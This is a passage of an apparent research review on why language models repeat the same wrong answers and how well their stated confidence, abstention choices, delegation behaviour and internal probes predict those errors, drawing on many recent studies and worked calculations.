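| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The result for Opus could be due to chance, but the other two probably are not.

The two studies calculate overlap differently. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those that Llama got right, while Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the GPQA questions in Ding's data, or roughly 24 of these 46. It therefore shared its wrong answer with Haiku on about 10 of 24 questions (42%) and with Opus on about 6 of 24 (25%). Both rates are still well above 9.6%. Tan and colleagues also applied a stricter rule, since Llama had to consistently make the same error, whereas Ding compared only each model's most common answer.

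This kind of overlap equals the rate at which the other model is also wrong multiplied by the rate at which the two wrong answers match. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, make a similar split in a study of 38 models. For GPT-4.1 and Haiku, the two rates are about 63% and 67%. Tan and colleagues report only the product, so an overlap of 9.6% could mean that Llama was wrong on 20% of the questions and matched Qwen's answer on about half of those, or that it was wrong on 60% and matched on 16% of those.

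Difficulty mainly affects how often both models are wrong. GPQA is hard even for strong models, and Claude Opus 4.7's most common answer was right on only 58% of Ding's questions. A 70-billion-parameter model can probably answer many of the trivia questions that a 14-billion-parameter model gets wrong, which alone would reduce the overlap in the test by Tan and colleagues. But wrong answers to hard questions don't always match, as the varied errors on AIME show.

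Answer format affects how often wrong answers match. Two models that choose wrong answers at random will match a third of the time on four-option questions, but almost never on open-ended ones. Even 9.6% is therefore probably far above chance for open answers, and the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured matches on two large collections of multiple-choice results. When both models were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on four-option questions, against 33% by chance. On questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More options reduced matching, but much less than random choice would predict.

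One reason is that most models tend to choose the same wrong option on some questions. Tieman and Markou found that the wrong answers of two different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if errors were spread evenly over the options. They therefore estimated the rate of chance matches separately for each question, using the wrong answers of the other 36 models. Pairs of models still shared errors more often than this baseline. The excess averaged 17% of its possible maximum for the 20% of pairs whose writing was most alike in structure, and 9% for the 20% whose writing was least alike. Some of that excess may come from differences in question difficulty, because the baseline assumes that a given model is as likely to be wrong on one question as on any other.

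A single model can repeat its errors more consistently on questions without answer options than on multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of errors were highly consistent on questions that required a calculation from financial tables and had no options, compared with 48% to 60% in the three multiple-choice collections. A calculation may have one likely mistake that always leads to the same wrong number.

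The studies also tested different models. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were more accurate models, even after accounting for shared developers. This could explain why Ding's models, which were mostly newer and stronger, shared more errors than the pair that Tan and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also fit this pattern. Both models were consistently wrong in 159 of 4,264 comparisons, while independent errors would have produced only about 45 shared errors of any kind. But that baseline does not account for differences in question difficulty, and the same question can appear in several comparisons.

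Difficulty and answer format can thus explain much of the difference between 9.6% and Ding's results, and differences between the models may explain some of the rest. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the same models the same questions with and without answer options, but none of these studies did so.

### Why models repeat wrong answers

Tan and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text and biases from later training, but they did not test either cause. If many web pages give the same false answer, a model trained to predict that text could learn to give it too. Repeated sampling would not correct the error, because every attempt draws on the same learned probabilities.

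*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), which tested models on the effects of real policies, provides some indirect evidence. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5% overall, and from 69% to 71.9% on a group of counter-intuitive cases, so the models tended to repeat their errors. When a policy had increased something, 72% of the wrong answers predicted a decrease rather than no significant change. This fits the idea that models follow a plausible but mistaken view of cause and effect. It does not show where that view came from, because the study compared intuitive and counter-intuitive questions without changing what the models had learned.

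Qwen and Llama have few repeated errors in common, which is evidence against widespread misconceptions being the main cause of errors on trivia and science questions. A falsehood common on the web should mislead many models, since their training texts probably overlap a good deal. But the larger Llama model may have learned the right answer despite the misconception, so two models of similar ability would make a better test. Errors that only one model repeats could come from rarer mistakes in its training text, or from it confusing two similar facts.

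Later training could make any of these errors more consistent. Developers usually train chat models further on human judgements of their answers, and Ding notes that this can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. His data fit this explanation, but he did not test it by comparing models before and after this training.

Reasoning is the only cause proposed here that has been tested in a controlled experiment, in which Althoubi switched it on and off in the same model. The experiment explains why errors become more repetitive, but not why a model favours a particular wrong answer. Errors also repeat without reasoning. With it off, two wrong answers to the same GPQA question matched more than 60% of the time.

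Researchers could test the misconception theory directly by counting how often each wrong answer the model repeats appears in its training text, compared with the right answer. This is possible for Olmo 3, whose developers have published its training data. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a small model on texts that differ only in how often they repeat a chosen falsehood, then ask both copies the same question many times.

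## Experiments on what models say about their confidence and how they act on it

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a low stated confidence could still alert the user. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) provide a little evidence on this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions, and each model gave an answer and a confidence together. They then showed each model its answer and asked how likely it was to be true. Finally, they asked each question three more times and counted how many of the new answers matched the first.

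Meyer and colleagues also read every answer their grading program had marked wrong. Five of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and four of Sonnet's 12 were not clear errors. In one case the answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was correct. They dropped one question, about the origin of French fries, because its answer is disputed. That left 99 questions, with nine errors by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet.

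| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability of being true, stated afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement did worst partly because the models sometimes repeated an error in all three extra answers. This happened with four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, including a false claim about the origin of the ambulance. The program that compared answers may also have missed some matches, since it had earlier rejected "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell".

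Meyer and colleagues do not give a separate AUROC for the repeated errors, but a lower limit can be calculated from their figures. DeepSeek's nine errors and 90 right answers make 810 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.956 means that stated confidence misranked about 36 of them, counting a tie as half a mistake. Even if all 36 involved the four repeated errors, the AUROC for those four would be 0.90. The same calculation gives at least 0.75 for Sonnet's two repeated errors. Both limits are higher than P(True)'s average of 0.66 on self-consistent errors in the older models that Tan and colleagues tested.

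This result is encouraging, but it is based on a sample of six errors. Three extra answers are also a weak test of consistency, so the right answers may still have been more consistent than the repeated errors.

Stated confidence also depends on how the researcher asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request, or asked for the probability that the same answer was wrong, the reported probability moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4 and 9 of the 99 answers crossed 80%, so a program that accepted only answers above that level would have accepted them under one request and rejected them under the other.

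The gap in confidence between correct and incorrect claims was modest in longer text. DeepSeek wrote 100 claims about the lives of 20 people and gave its confidence in each. Its mean confidence was 92% on the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% on the five that it contradicted. The claims came from a single attempt, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek would repeat the five errors.

### Answers presented as the model's own

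A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Chat models receive a conversation as one text, with markers that show whether the user or the model wrote each part. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these markers to present the same answer as either the model's or the user's. They tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and asked for each model's confidence in each of the four options in turn.

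The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for a stated percentage and 0.27 for verbal labels such as "high". For individual models, the difference ranged from 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages to 0.46 for Qwen3 30B's labels. The researchers inserted all four options, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. The effect therefore comes from the position of the text in the conversation.

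Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. They found that this improved calibration, but better calibration doesn't necessarily mean the model is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Three of every four options were wrong, so lowering confidence on all of them would improve calibration by itself. A model that gave 90% to every option would be overconfident by 65 points, and one that gave 60% to every option would be overconfident by 35, but both would have an AUROC of 0.5.

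The effect could also shrink the confidence gap. If a model is already 90% confident in a right answer, presenting the answer as its own can add at most 10 points, while its confidence in a wrong answer could rise from 50% by the full amount. Experimenters therefore have to present right and wrong answers in the same way, and should expect the gap to depend on the presentation they choose. The study did not sort questions by repeated attempts, so it doesn't show whether models are especially likely to stick with errors they would repeat.

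### When confidence depends mostly on the model

Lee (2026), *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three students' answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The students were 17, 28 and 45 years old. Each model had to match the answers to the students' ages and genders and give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. Lee chose answers that go against stereotype. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal one, and the 45-year-old wrote about ice hockey.

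Lee reports how each model's confidence correlated with being right. If *r* is that correlation, *s* the standard deviation of the model's confidence and *a* its accuracy, then the difference in mean confidence between its right and wrong answers is

*r* × *s* / √(*a*(1 − *a*)).

The last column of the table applies this formula to Lee's figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Right minus wrong, in points |
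|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 68 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 88 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 62 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 34% | 73 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 85 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 22% | 88 | +0.2 |

Average confidence differed by up to 26 points between models, but by no more than 5 points between any one model's right and wrong answers. A stated confidence of 88 was therefore a sign that the answer came from Gemini or DeepSeek, but it was almost useless for judging whether the answer was right. Three models were significantly more confident when wrong. Koriat found the same reversal in people answering misleading questions. These texts were designed to mislead, so the result doesn't show how stated confidence works on ordinary questions.

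After Lee revealed the right matches, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations of its mistakes, far more often than any other model. Yet it had been the least accurate and most confident model when it first saw the texts without any background. It wrote each explanation in a separate conversation, so it could not apply what it had written.

Lee repeated the task many times, and some errors were consistent. In the plainest version, DeepSeek matched the teenager's text wrongly in 38 of 42 attempts, though its wrong answer varied, with the 28-year-old chosen 25 times and the 45-year-old 13 times. But three texts are far too few to form one set of questions a model answers reliably and another it consistently gets wrong, and Lee's confidence figures pool all the attempts.

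### Asking before the model answers

Researchers can prevent a model's confidence from being affected by seeing an answer if they ask for its confidence without showing one. *AwarenessBench*, a collection of tests by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), does this with 453 hard questions. Of these, 198 come from GPQA Diamond and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on many subjects. The model answers a question in one conversation. In a separate conversation, it sees the same question and says only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can solve it. The model scores a point if it says "Yes" to a question it answered correctly or "No" to one it got wrong.

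The separation prevents the model from checking a proposed answer, becoming more confident because the answer appears as its own, or taking a long, tidy chain of reasoning as a sign of success, all of which could influence the measurement. The model can still work on the problem before replying, particularly if it is a reasoning model, so "Yes" may mean that it has just found an answer.

The separation does not control for how hard the questions are in general. Suppose a model gets 60% of the GPQA questions right and 10% of the others. If it could tell only which collection a question came from, and said "Yes" to all of GPQA and "No" to everything else, it would score 77%. Saying "No" to every question would score 68%. A model can therefore score high on this test because it gets few questions right or because it recognizes which questions look hard. An AUROC within each collection would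 be more informative.

Li and colleagues sampled each question five times and averaged the results rather than sorting the questions. Five samples would have been too few to sort them reliably. For models without reasoning, they also set the temperature to 0, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. The scores do not show whether models said "No" more often to questions they always got wrong than to questions they got wrong only once.

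### The delegate game

Psychologists cannot ask animals how confident they are, so they let an animal skip a test when it is unsure and observe which tests it skips. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea to language models. In the delegate game, a model can answer each question itself or hand it to a teammate, and it tries to maximise the team's number of correct answers. The prompt includes results from an invented earlier round so the model can judge how good the teammate is. Before the game, the model answers all the questions alone, as a baseline.

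A model that can tell which questions it gets wrong should keep the questions it got right in the baseline test and delegate the others. An interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, measured this as a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The highest correlation was 0.32. For a model that got half the questions right and delegated half, a correlation of 0.32 would mean keeping 66% of the questions it had got right and 34% of those it had got wrong.

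Models could reach such a score by judging the question rather than their own ability. Ackerman therefore adjusted for the question's subject, its length, how hard people had rated it and similar cues. Many of the 17 models still showed an effect, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3 on any of the four sets of questions. Ackerman also asked some models what share of college-educated people would know each answer. Together with the other cues, this estimate often predicted delegation as accurately as the model's own success did. Some cues were misleading, as several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them.

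Delegation correlated more strongly with the spread of a model's probabilities than with correctness. When Ackerman replaced baseline correctness with the entropy of the probabilities over the four options, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. A higher correlation is to be expected because entropy is a finer measure than right or wrong. It would also be expected if models based delegation on their own consistency, in which case a model that always answers "Sydney" should answer that question rather than delegate it, even if that answer is wrong.

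Delegation also reflects tendencies that have little to do with confidence. OpenAI's models tended to answer too often, and some models hardly ever deferred even to a teammate with a perfect record. In the interim report, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, and most of this pattern remained in a version with no teammate, where the model could pass instead. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

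Ackerman did not separate consistent errors from occasional ones. Most baseline results came from one answer per question, and on the questions that models chose to answer themselves, they changed nearly 30% of their answers between the baseline test and the game. Some questions that a model seemed to misjudge may therefore have been ones it answered inconsistently. Running the baseline test 30 times would identify the questions a model consistently gets right or consistently gets wrong, and the experimenter could then compare how often it delegates each kind.

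### Does confidence cause a model to abstain?

Confidence and behaviour could be linked because both depend on something else, such as the wording of the question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tried to change confidence directly in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions, and gave each one four options. Four models first answered every question, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and, separately, the model's stated confidence. The researchers then asked the models the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

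GPT-4o got 637 of 1,000 questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it did so on 566 questions and answered the other 434, getting 300 right and 134 wrong. If it had chosen 434 questions at random, it would have got about 276 right and 158 wrong, while perfect self-knowledge would have given it 434 right. Its choice of questions was therefore only slightly better than chance, and the drop in wrong answers from 363 to 134 came mostly from answering fewer questions. The instructions may partly explain this result, because they included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, when all of them did.

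GPT-4o's confidence, measured as the probability of its chosen option, was nonetheless the best predictor of whether it would abstain. Kumaran and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, including a difficulty score from asking GPT-4o each question 20 times with the options shuffled. This score added little once they accounted for confidence. At the same confidence, GPT-4o was about as likely to answer a question it usually gets wrong as one it usually gets right, as we would expect if it had no further sense of its repeated errors. However, this result is an average over all the questions, and the researchers used the 20 attempts only as a statistical control. Sorting the questions by those attempts would have directly tested whether GPT-4o had such a sense.

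To change confidence, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity they could alter. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with confidence and 25 without, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two groups. They then altered Gemma's activity on 500 other questions by adding this difference, which should raise confidence, or subtracting it, which should lower confidence. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any alteration, 66.5% under the strongest alteration towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest alteration towards high confidence.

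This shows that activity related to confidence affects abstention, but it is less clear that the activity represents a belief about being right. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups by how much more probable the best answer was than the option to abstain, so the difference in activity may include a signal that directly makes Gemma more or less likely to abstain. Their further analysis attributes 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstain option and the real answers. But Gemma abstains whenever that option is the most probable, so this shift is almost the same as the decision it is meant to explain. Choosing the groups by Gemma's probabilities from the first round, when it could not abstain, would have been a better test.

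In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probability of the chosen option, although it was worse than that probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. So stated confidence, whatever it measures, is more than a rough copy of the models' answer probabilities.

### Bets, searches and challenges

Other experiments have found a weaker connection between confidence and action. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then put the models in three situations where that confidence should have guided their behaviour.

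In one experiment, the models estimated how likely future events were and then bet up to $100 on them at a prediction market's odds. Each model bet on the side its own estimate favoured at most 79% of the time, and several did so less than half the time. Most models' bets were further from the best choice than not betting would have been, at least when the instructions called for some caution about losses.

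Models' bets may seem to contradict their stated beliefs partly because the models get the arithmetic wrong. Suppose a model thinks an event is 60% likely and the market puts it at 80%. A bet on "yes" costs 80 cents and returns 60 cents on average, while a bet on "no" costs 20 cents and returns 40. The model should therefore bet on "no", even though it thinks the event is likely. If it simply bet on the outcome it thought more likely, it would seem to contradict its own beliefs. Pal and colleagues checked that most models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but that check would not reveal this mistake because both sides of the coin are equally likely.

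In the search experiment, the models answered TriviaQA questions and gave their confidence. In a separate conversation, they saw the same questions and could call a search tool if they were unsure. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct. A consistent model would search more often as its confidence fell. Pal and colleagues measured this consistency on a scale from −1 to 1, and most models were only moderately consistent. Mistral Small's stated confidence and Llama 3.1 8B's answer probabilities were almost unrelated to whether they searched.

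In the last experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were somewhat more likely to keep answers they had been confident in, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. For some open models, Pal and colleagues also measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers. Agreement had the highest average consistency with behaviour, 0.61, compared with 0.47 for answer probability and 0.36 for stated confidence. The comparison is uneven because they tried agreement only in this experiment.

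None of the three experiments separated consistent errors from occasional ones. The betting experiment could not have done so, because nobody yet knew the right answers and it compared a model's actions only with the model's own estimates. The search experiment could easily be extended to separate them. If models rarely search on questions where they always give the same wrong answer, the search tool will not correct the errors users most need it to correct.

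Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch and think both probably contribute. The usual measures may miss the confidence a model acts on, or a model may have no single, stable confidence. The change of prompt could also explain some of the mismatch, since many answers changed between the baseline test and the delegate game.

### Why words and actions can disagree

A model that states 95% confidence in every answer might still delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong, so its actions can show differences in confidence that its statements don't. Ackerman avoids stated confidence for a related reason. Models are trained on human writing, including people's descriptions of their own doubts, so they can produce plausible statements of confidence without drawing on any internal signal. A choice between answering and delegating in an unfamiliar game is harder to copy from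 that writing.

A model's stated confidence can also reveal a gap between questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong when its actions don't, because its actions depend on its threshold for answering as well as on its confidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident when right and 60% confident when wrong, and answers whenever its confidence is above 50%. It will never delegate or abstain, so its actions show no gap, but its stated confidence shows a gap of 30 points. Another model with the same confidence and a threshold of 75% would answer only the questions it gets right, and would appear to have perfect self-knowledge.

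One solution is to vary the confidence threshold below which a model is told to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues did this in the final part of their study, using thresholds from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. With a single threshold, a researcher could have mistaken this caution for doubt about particular answers. The wording of the instruction also has to suit the model. Gemma rarely abstained with the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

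### How often models guess instead of declining

The largest regular test of whether models decline questions they cannot answer is AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how it works. Models answer 6,000 specialist questions on 42 topics without any tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. The firm then calculates a "hallucination rate",

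*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*),

where *i* is the number of wrong answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones and *a* the number of questions the model declined. It is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or getting part of the way.

The rate can change quickly between one company's models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and said the improvement had not reduced accuracy. Later that month, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the firm attributed part of the gains in Google's new model to fewer hallucinations.

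A low rate does not by itself show that a model can tell which questions it would get wrong, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. At one point the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' results page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A low rate is ambiguous even when accuracy is reasonable. If a model answers 30% of the questions correctly and declines nearly all the rest, it may be able to answer only those 30% and be almost perfect at telling which questions it would get wrong, or it may be able to answer half the questions but decline whenever it is at all uncertain. To find out which, Artificial Analysis would have to make the model answer the questions it declined, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their first round.

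The rate is also a poor guide to how far to trust the answers a model gives. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and Claude 4.5 Haiku 26%. But GPT-5 answered 39% of all the questions correctly and Haiku 16%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, 44% of GPT-5's answers were right and 42% of Haiku's, so the two models' answers were about equally likely to be wrong.

Artificial Analysis asks each question only once, so its results cannot show which errors are consistent. Under the convention used for longer runs of attempts, one wrong answer rules out only success rates above 95%. If asked again, the model might repeat the wrong answer, give a different wrong answer, answer correctly, or give no answer.

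Jackson and colleagues justify the single attempt by showing that a model's overall score hardly changes between runs. Over ten repetitions with a sample of models, the score's standard deviation was below 0.005, presumably meaning half a percentage point. But the total can be stable even when the individual answers are not. Suppose one model gives the same wrong answers to the same 1,000 questions every time, while another has a one-in-three chance of giving a wrong answer to each of 3,000 questions and otherwise declines to answer. Both give about 1,000 wrong answers in each run. The second model's total would have a standard deviation of only 26 questions, or 0.4% of the collection, so it would look nearly as stable as the first. Comparing the answers to each question across the ten repetitions would show which of the two a real model resembles.

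## Experiments that read a model's internal activity

A model's stated confidence changes with the wording of the request, and its decision to abstain depends on how cautious the model is. Researchers can avoid both problems by looking for signs of error in the calculations behind an answer. This requires access to the model's internals, so nearly all of these experiments use small open models.

### How a probe works

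A language model processes text in a series of layers. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which later layers build on. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers.

To build a probe, a researcher collects a model's answers to a few thousand questions, grades them, and records a hidden state for each one. The usual probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right:

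probability = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *wₙhₙ* + *b*).

The *h*s are the numbers in the hidden state, the *w*s are the probe's weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights until right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions. Because the probe can only weight and add numbers, a high AUROC suggests that the hidden state contains information about whether an answer is right in a fairly direct form.

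How well a hidden state predicts whether an answer is correct depends on the token at which it is read. If a model answers "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", a researcher could read the hidden state at the end of the question, at "Hartford", or at the last token. Orgad and colleagues compared these positions using Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to TriviaQA questions. The AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the answer itself and 0.71 at the last token. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.74 in the same comparison.

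### What a probe may be reading instead

A probe learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training set. If a model gets most questions about recent events wrong because its training text ends earlier, a probe could score well just by recognising recent dates.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether the question alone could predict correctness by training classifiers on its words, length, subject, expected difficulty and any year it mentioned. On 784 questions, a probe that read Qwen3-1.7B's internal activity before it answered was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. On obscure facts from before the model's training cutoff, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate. Most of what it had learned about correctness was therefore available from the question.

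The result was very different for Llama 3.2 3B, whose probe beat the question-based classifiers by 25 points on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, and by 21 points on TriviaQA. Qwen3-1.7B's margins on the same two collections were about 4 and 10 points. Model size doesn't seem to explain this, because Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three models, had a margin of only 6 points on PopQA. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had confidently answered wrong, but Kazei found no such step in the reports on Qwen3. That training could have given Llama a clearer internal signal, but the two families differ in many other ways.

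In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which had learned nothing. On questions about company accounts, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.625, because even a random network preserves some features of the text. A probe that scores 0.70 on such questions is therefore less impressive than a comparison with the usual baseline of 0.5 suggests.

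If hidden states contained one general record of correctness, a probe trained on one kind of question should also work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested this on ten datasets and found that transferred probes rarely did better than token probabilities, except between tasks that needed similar skills. *DECK* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74 for probes trained and tested on TriviaQA. The same kind of probe failed at two of the four layers tested when moved to another dataset, and worked only weakly at the other two.

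Even a nearly perfect probe may detect something other than what the user needs. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in earlier steps of arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

### Why consistently wrong answers are harder to pick out

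Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognise how a model would behave over 30 attempts at a question. Each probe read the hidden state of a single greedy answer and tried to separate one type of question from all the others. These are the ranges over four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA:

| Type of question | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Consistently correct | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | 0.59–0.67 |
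| Two competing answers | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

These probes had to separate consistently incorrect questions from scattered errors as well as from questions the model gets right. A group in the middle of a scale is hard to separate from groups on both sides, so the low score for consistently incorrect questions does not necessarily mean that the model barely distinguishes them from the ones it gets right.

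Suppose a model answers 50% of questions consistently right and 20% consistently wrong, and gives varying answers to the other 30%. Suppose a probe reads a single quantity that is always highest for the consistently right questions and always lowest for those with varying answers. The probe would separate consistently right from consistently wrong questions perfectly, but its AUROC for distinguishing the consistently wrong questions from all others would be only 0.63. If the quantity were the same for consistently right and consistently wrong questions, that AUROC would be 0.69. The observed scores of 0.59 to 0.67 are therefore compatible with either a large or a very small internal difference between these two groups.

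The table does show that the probes found no distinctive sign of a repeated error. They could have used any combination of thousands of numbers, so a clear sign would probably have led to a higher score. Measuring the gap requires a probe that directly compares questions the model consistently gets right with those it consistently gets wrong.

### Letting a probe choose the answer

In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues used a probe to score the 30 answers that Mistral-7B-Instruct had given to each question, and took the highest-scoring one as the final answer. This raised accuracy on all three question collections they tried. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question, including those where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but had also given the right one at least once. Accuracy improved little on TriviaQA questions that the model mostly got right.

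The large gains come partly from how the questions were selected. When Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once, a majority vote would be wrong, and an answer drawn at random from the 30 would be right only 3% of the time. Choosing at random between the two names would be right half the time. A probe could therefore beat the majority vote and the random draw just by giving less weight to how often an answer appeared. A better baseline would choose at random among the *different* answers.

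The method also cannot help if none of the 30 answers is right, as with the questions that belong most clearly in the consistently wrong set. For those questions, a researcher needs another way to tell whether the model has the right answer stored.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues tried to separate errors a model makes out of ignorance from errors it makes despite knowing the answer. They attributed an error to ignorance if the model got the question wrong in all six attempts. They classified an error as "despite knowledge" if the model had been right in all six attempts but gave a wrong answer after they changed the prompt. Some of the new prompts came from a hesitant user, and one described students who only needed to pass a test.

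To check that the two kinds of error differ inside the model, they used steering, the technique Kumaran and colleagues had used to raise and lower Gemma's confidence. They shifted the model's activity away from the average for wrong answers and towards the average for right ones. Steering adds no facts about the particular question, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge, compared with 5% to 7% of those attributed to ignorance. Across all their tests, the highest figures were 22% and just under 8%, respectively.

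This supports the split, but steering failed to correct about four in five of the errors made despite knowledge. The difference may also partly reflect how unstable those answers were. A change of prompt had been enough to turn them from right to wrong, so a change in internal activity might easily turn them back. Steering also corrected a few of the errors attributed to ignorance, which suggests that six wrong answers do not prove ignorance.

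Models were also confident in some of the errors they made despite knowing the answer. Simhi and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from errors. On average, confidence exceeded that threshold in between 9% and 43% of the errors despite knowledge, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Under realistic prompts, Mistral incorrectly answered about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it knew, and 18% of those errors were confident by the first-token measure, which is about 1% of the questions it knew. The same calculation gives about 4% for Natural Questions.

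The confident errors were more likely than other errors to recur when the prompt changed. On Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The researchers also tested signals for deciding when a model should abstain. Signals based on the model's certainty missed many of the confident errors, while probes detected them almost as well as other errors.

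There is similar evidence from a commercial model, although it comes from direct questions rather than internal activity. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked a Claude model to choose between two candidates, and separately asked it about the two facts needed to make the choice. The model knew both facts in 76% of cases but still chose wrongly in 19% of those. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors. At most 5.5% of its errors came from knowing neither fact.

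### Right answers that a model almost never gives

A model may also rank the right answer above every wrong one internally and still never produce it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and added the right answer if it was not among them.

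They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score. The result depends on the scoring method. When they asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, a probability of 76%. It gave "Volvo" 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. The two right answers and four wrong ones formed eight pairs. Gemma's answer probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and a probe ranked all eight.

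On average, probes found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the model's outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one in about one in six of these questions, or 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% of all questions when the model also had to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

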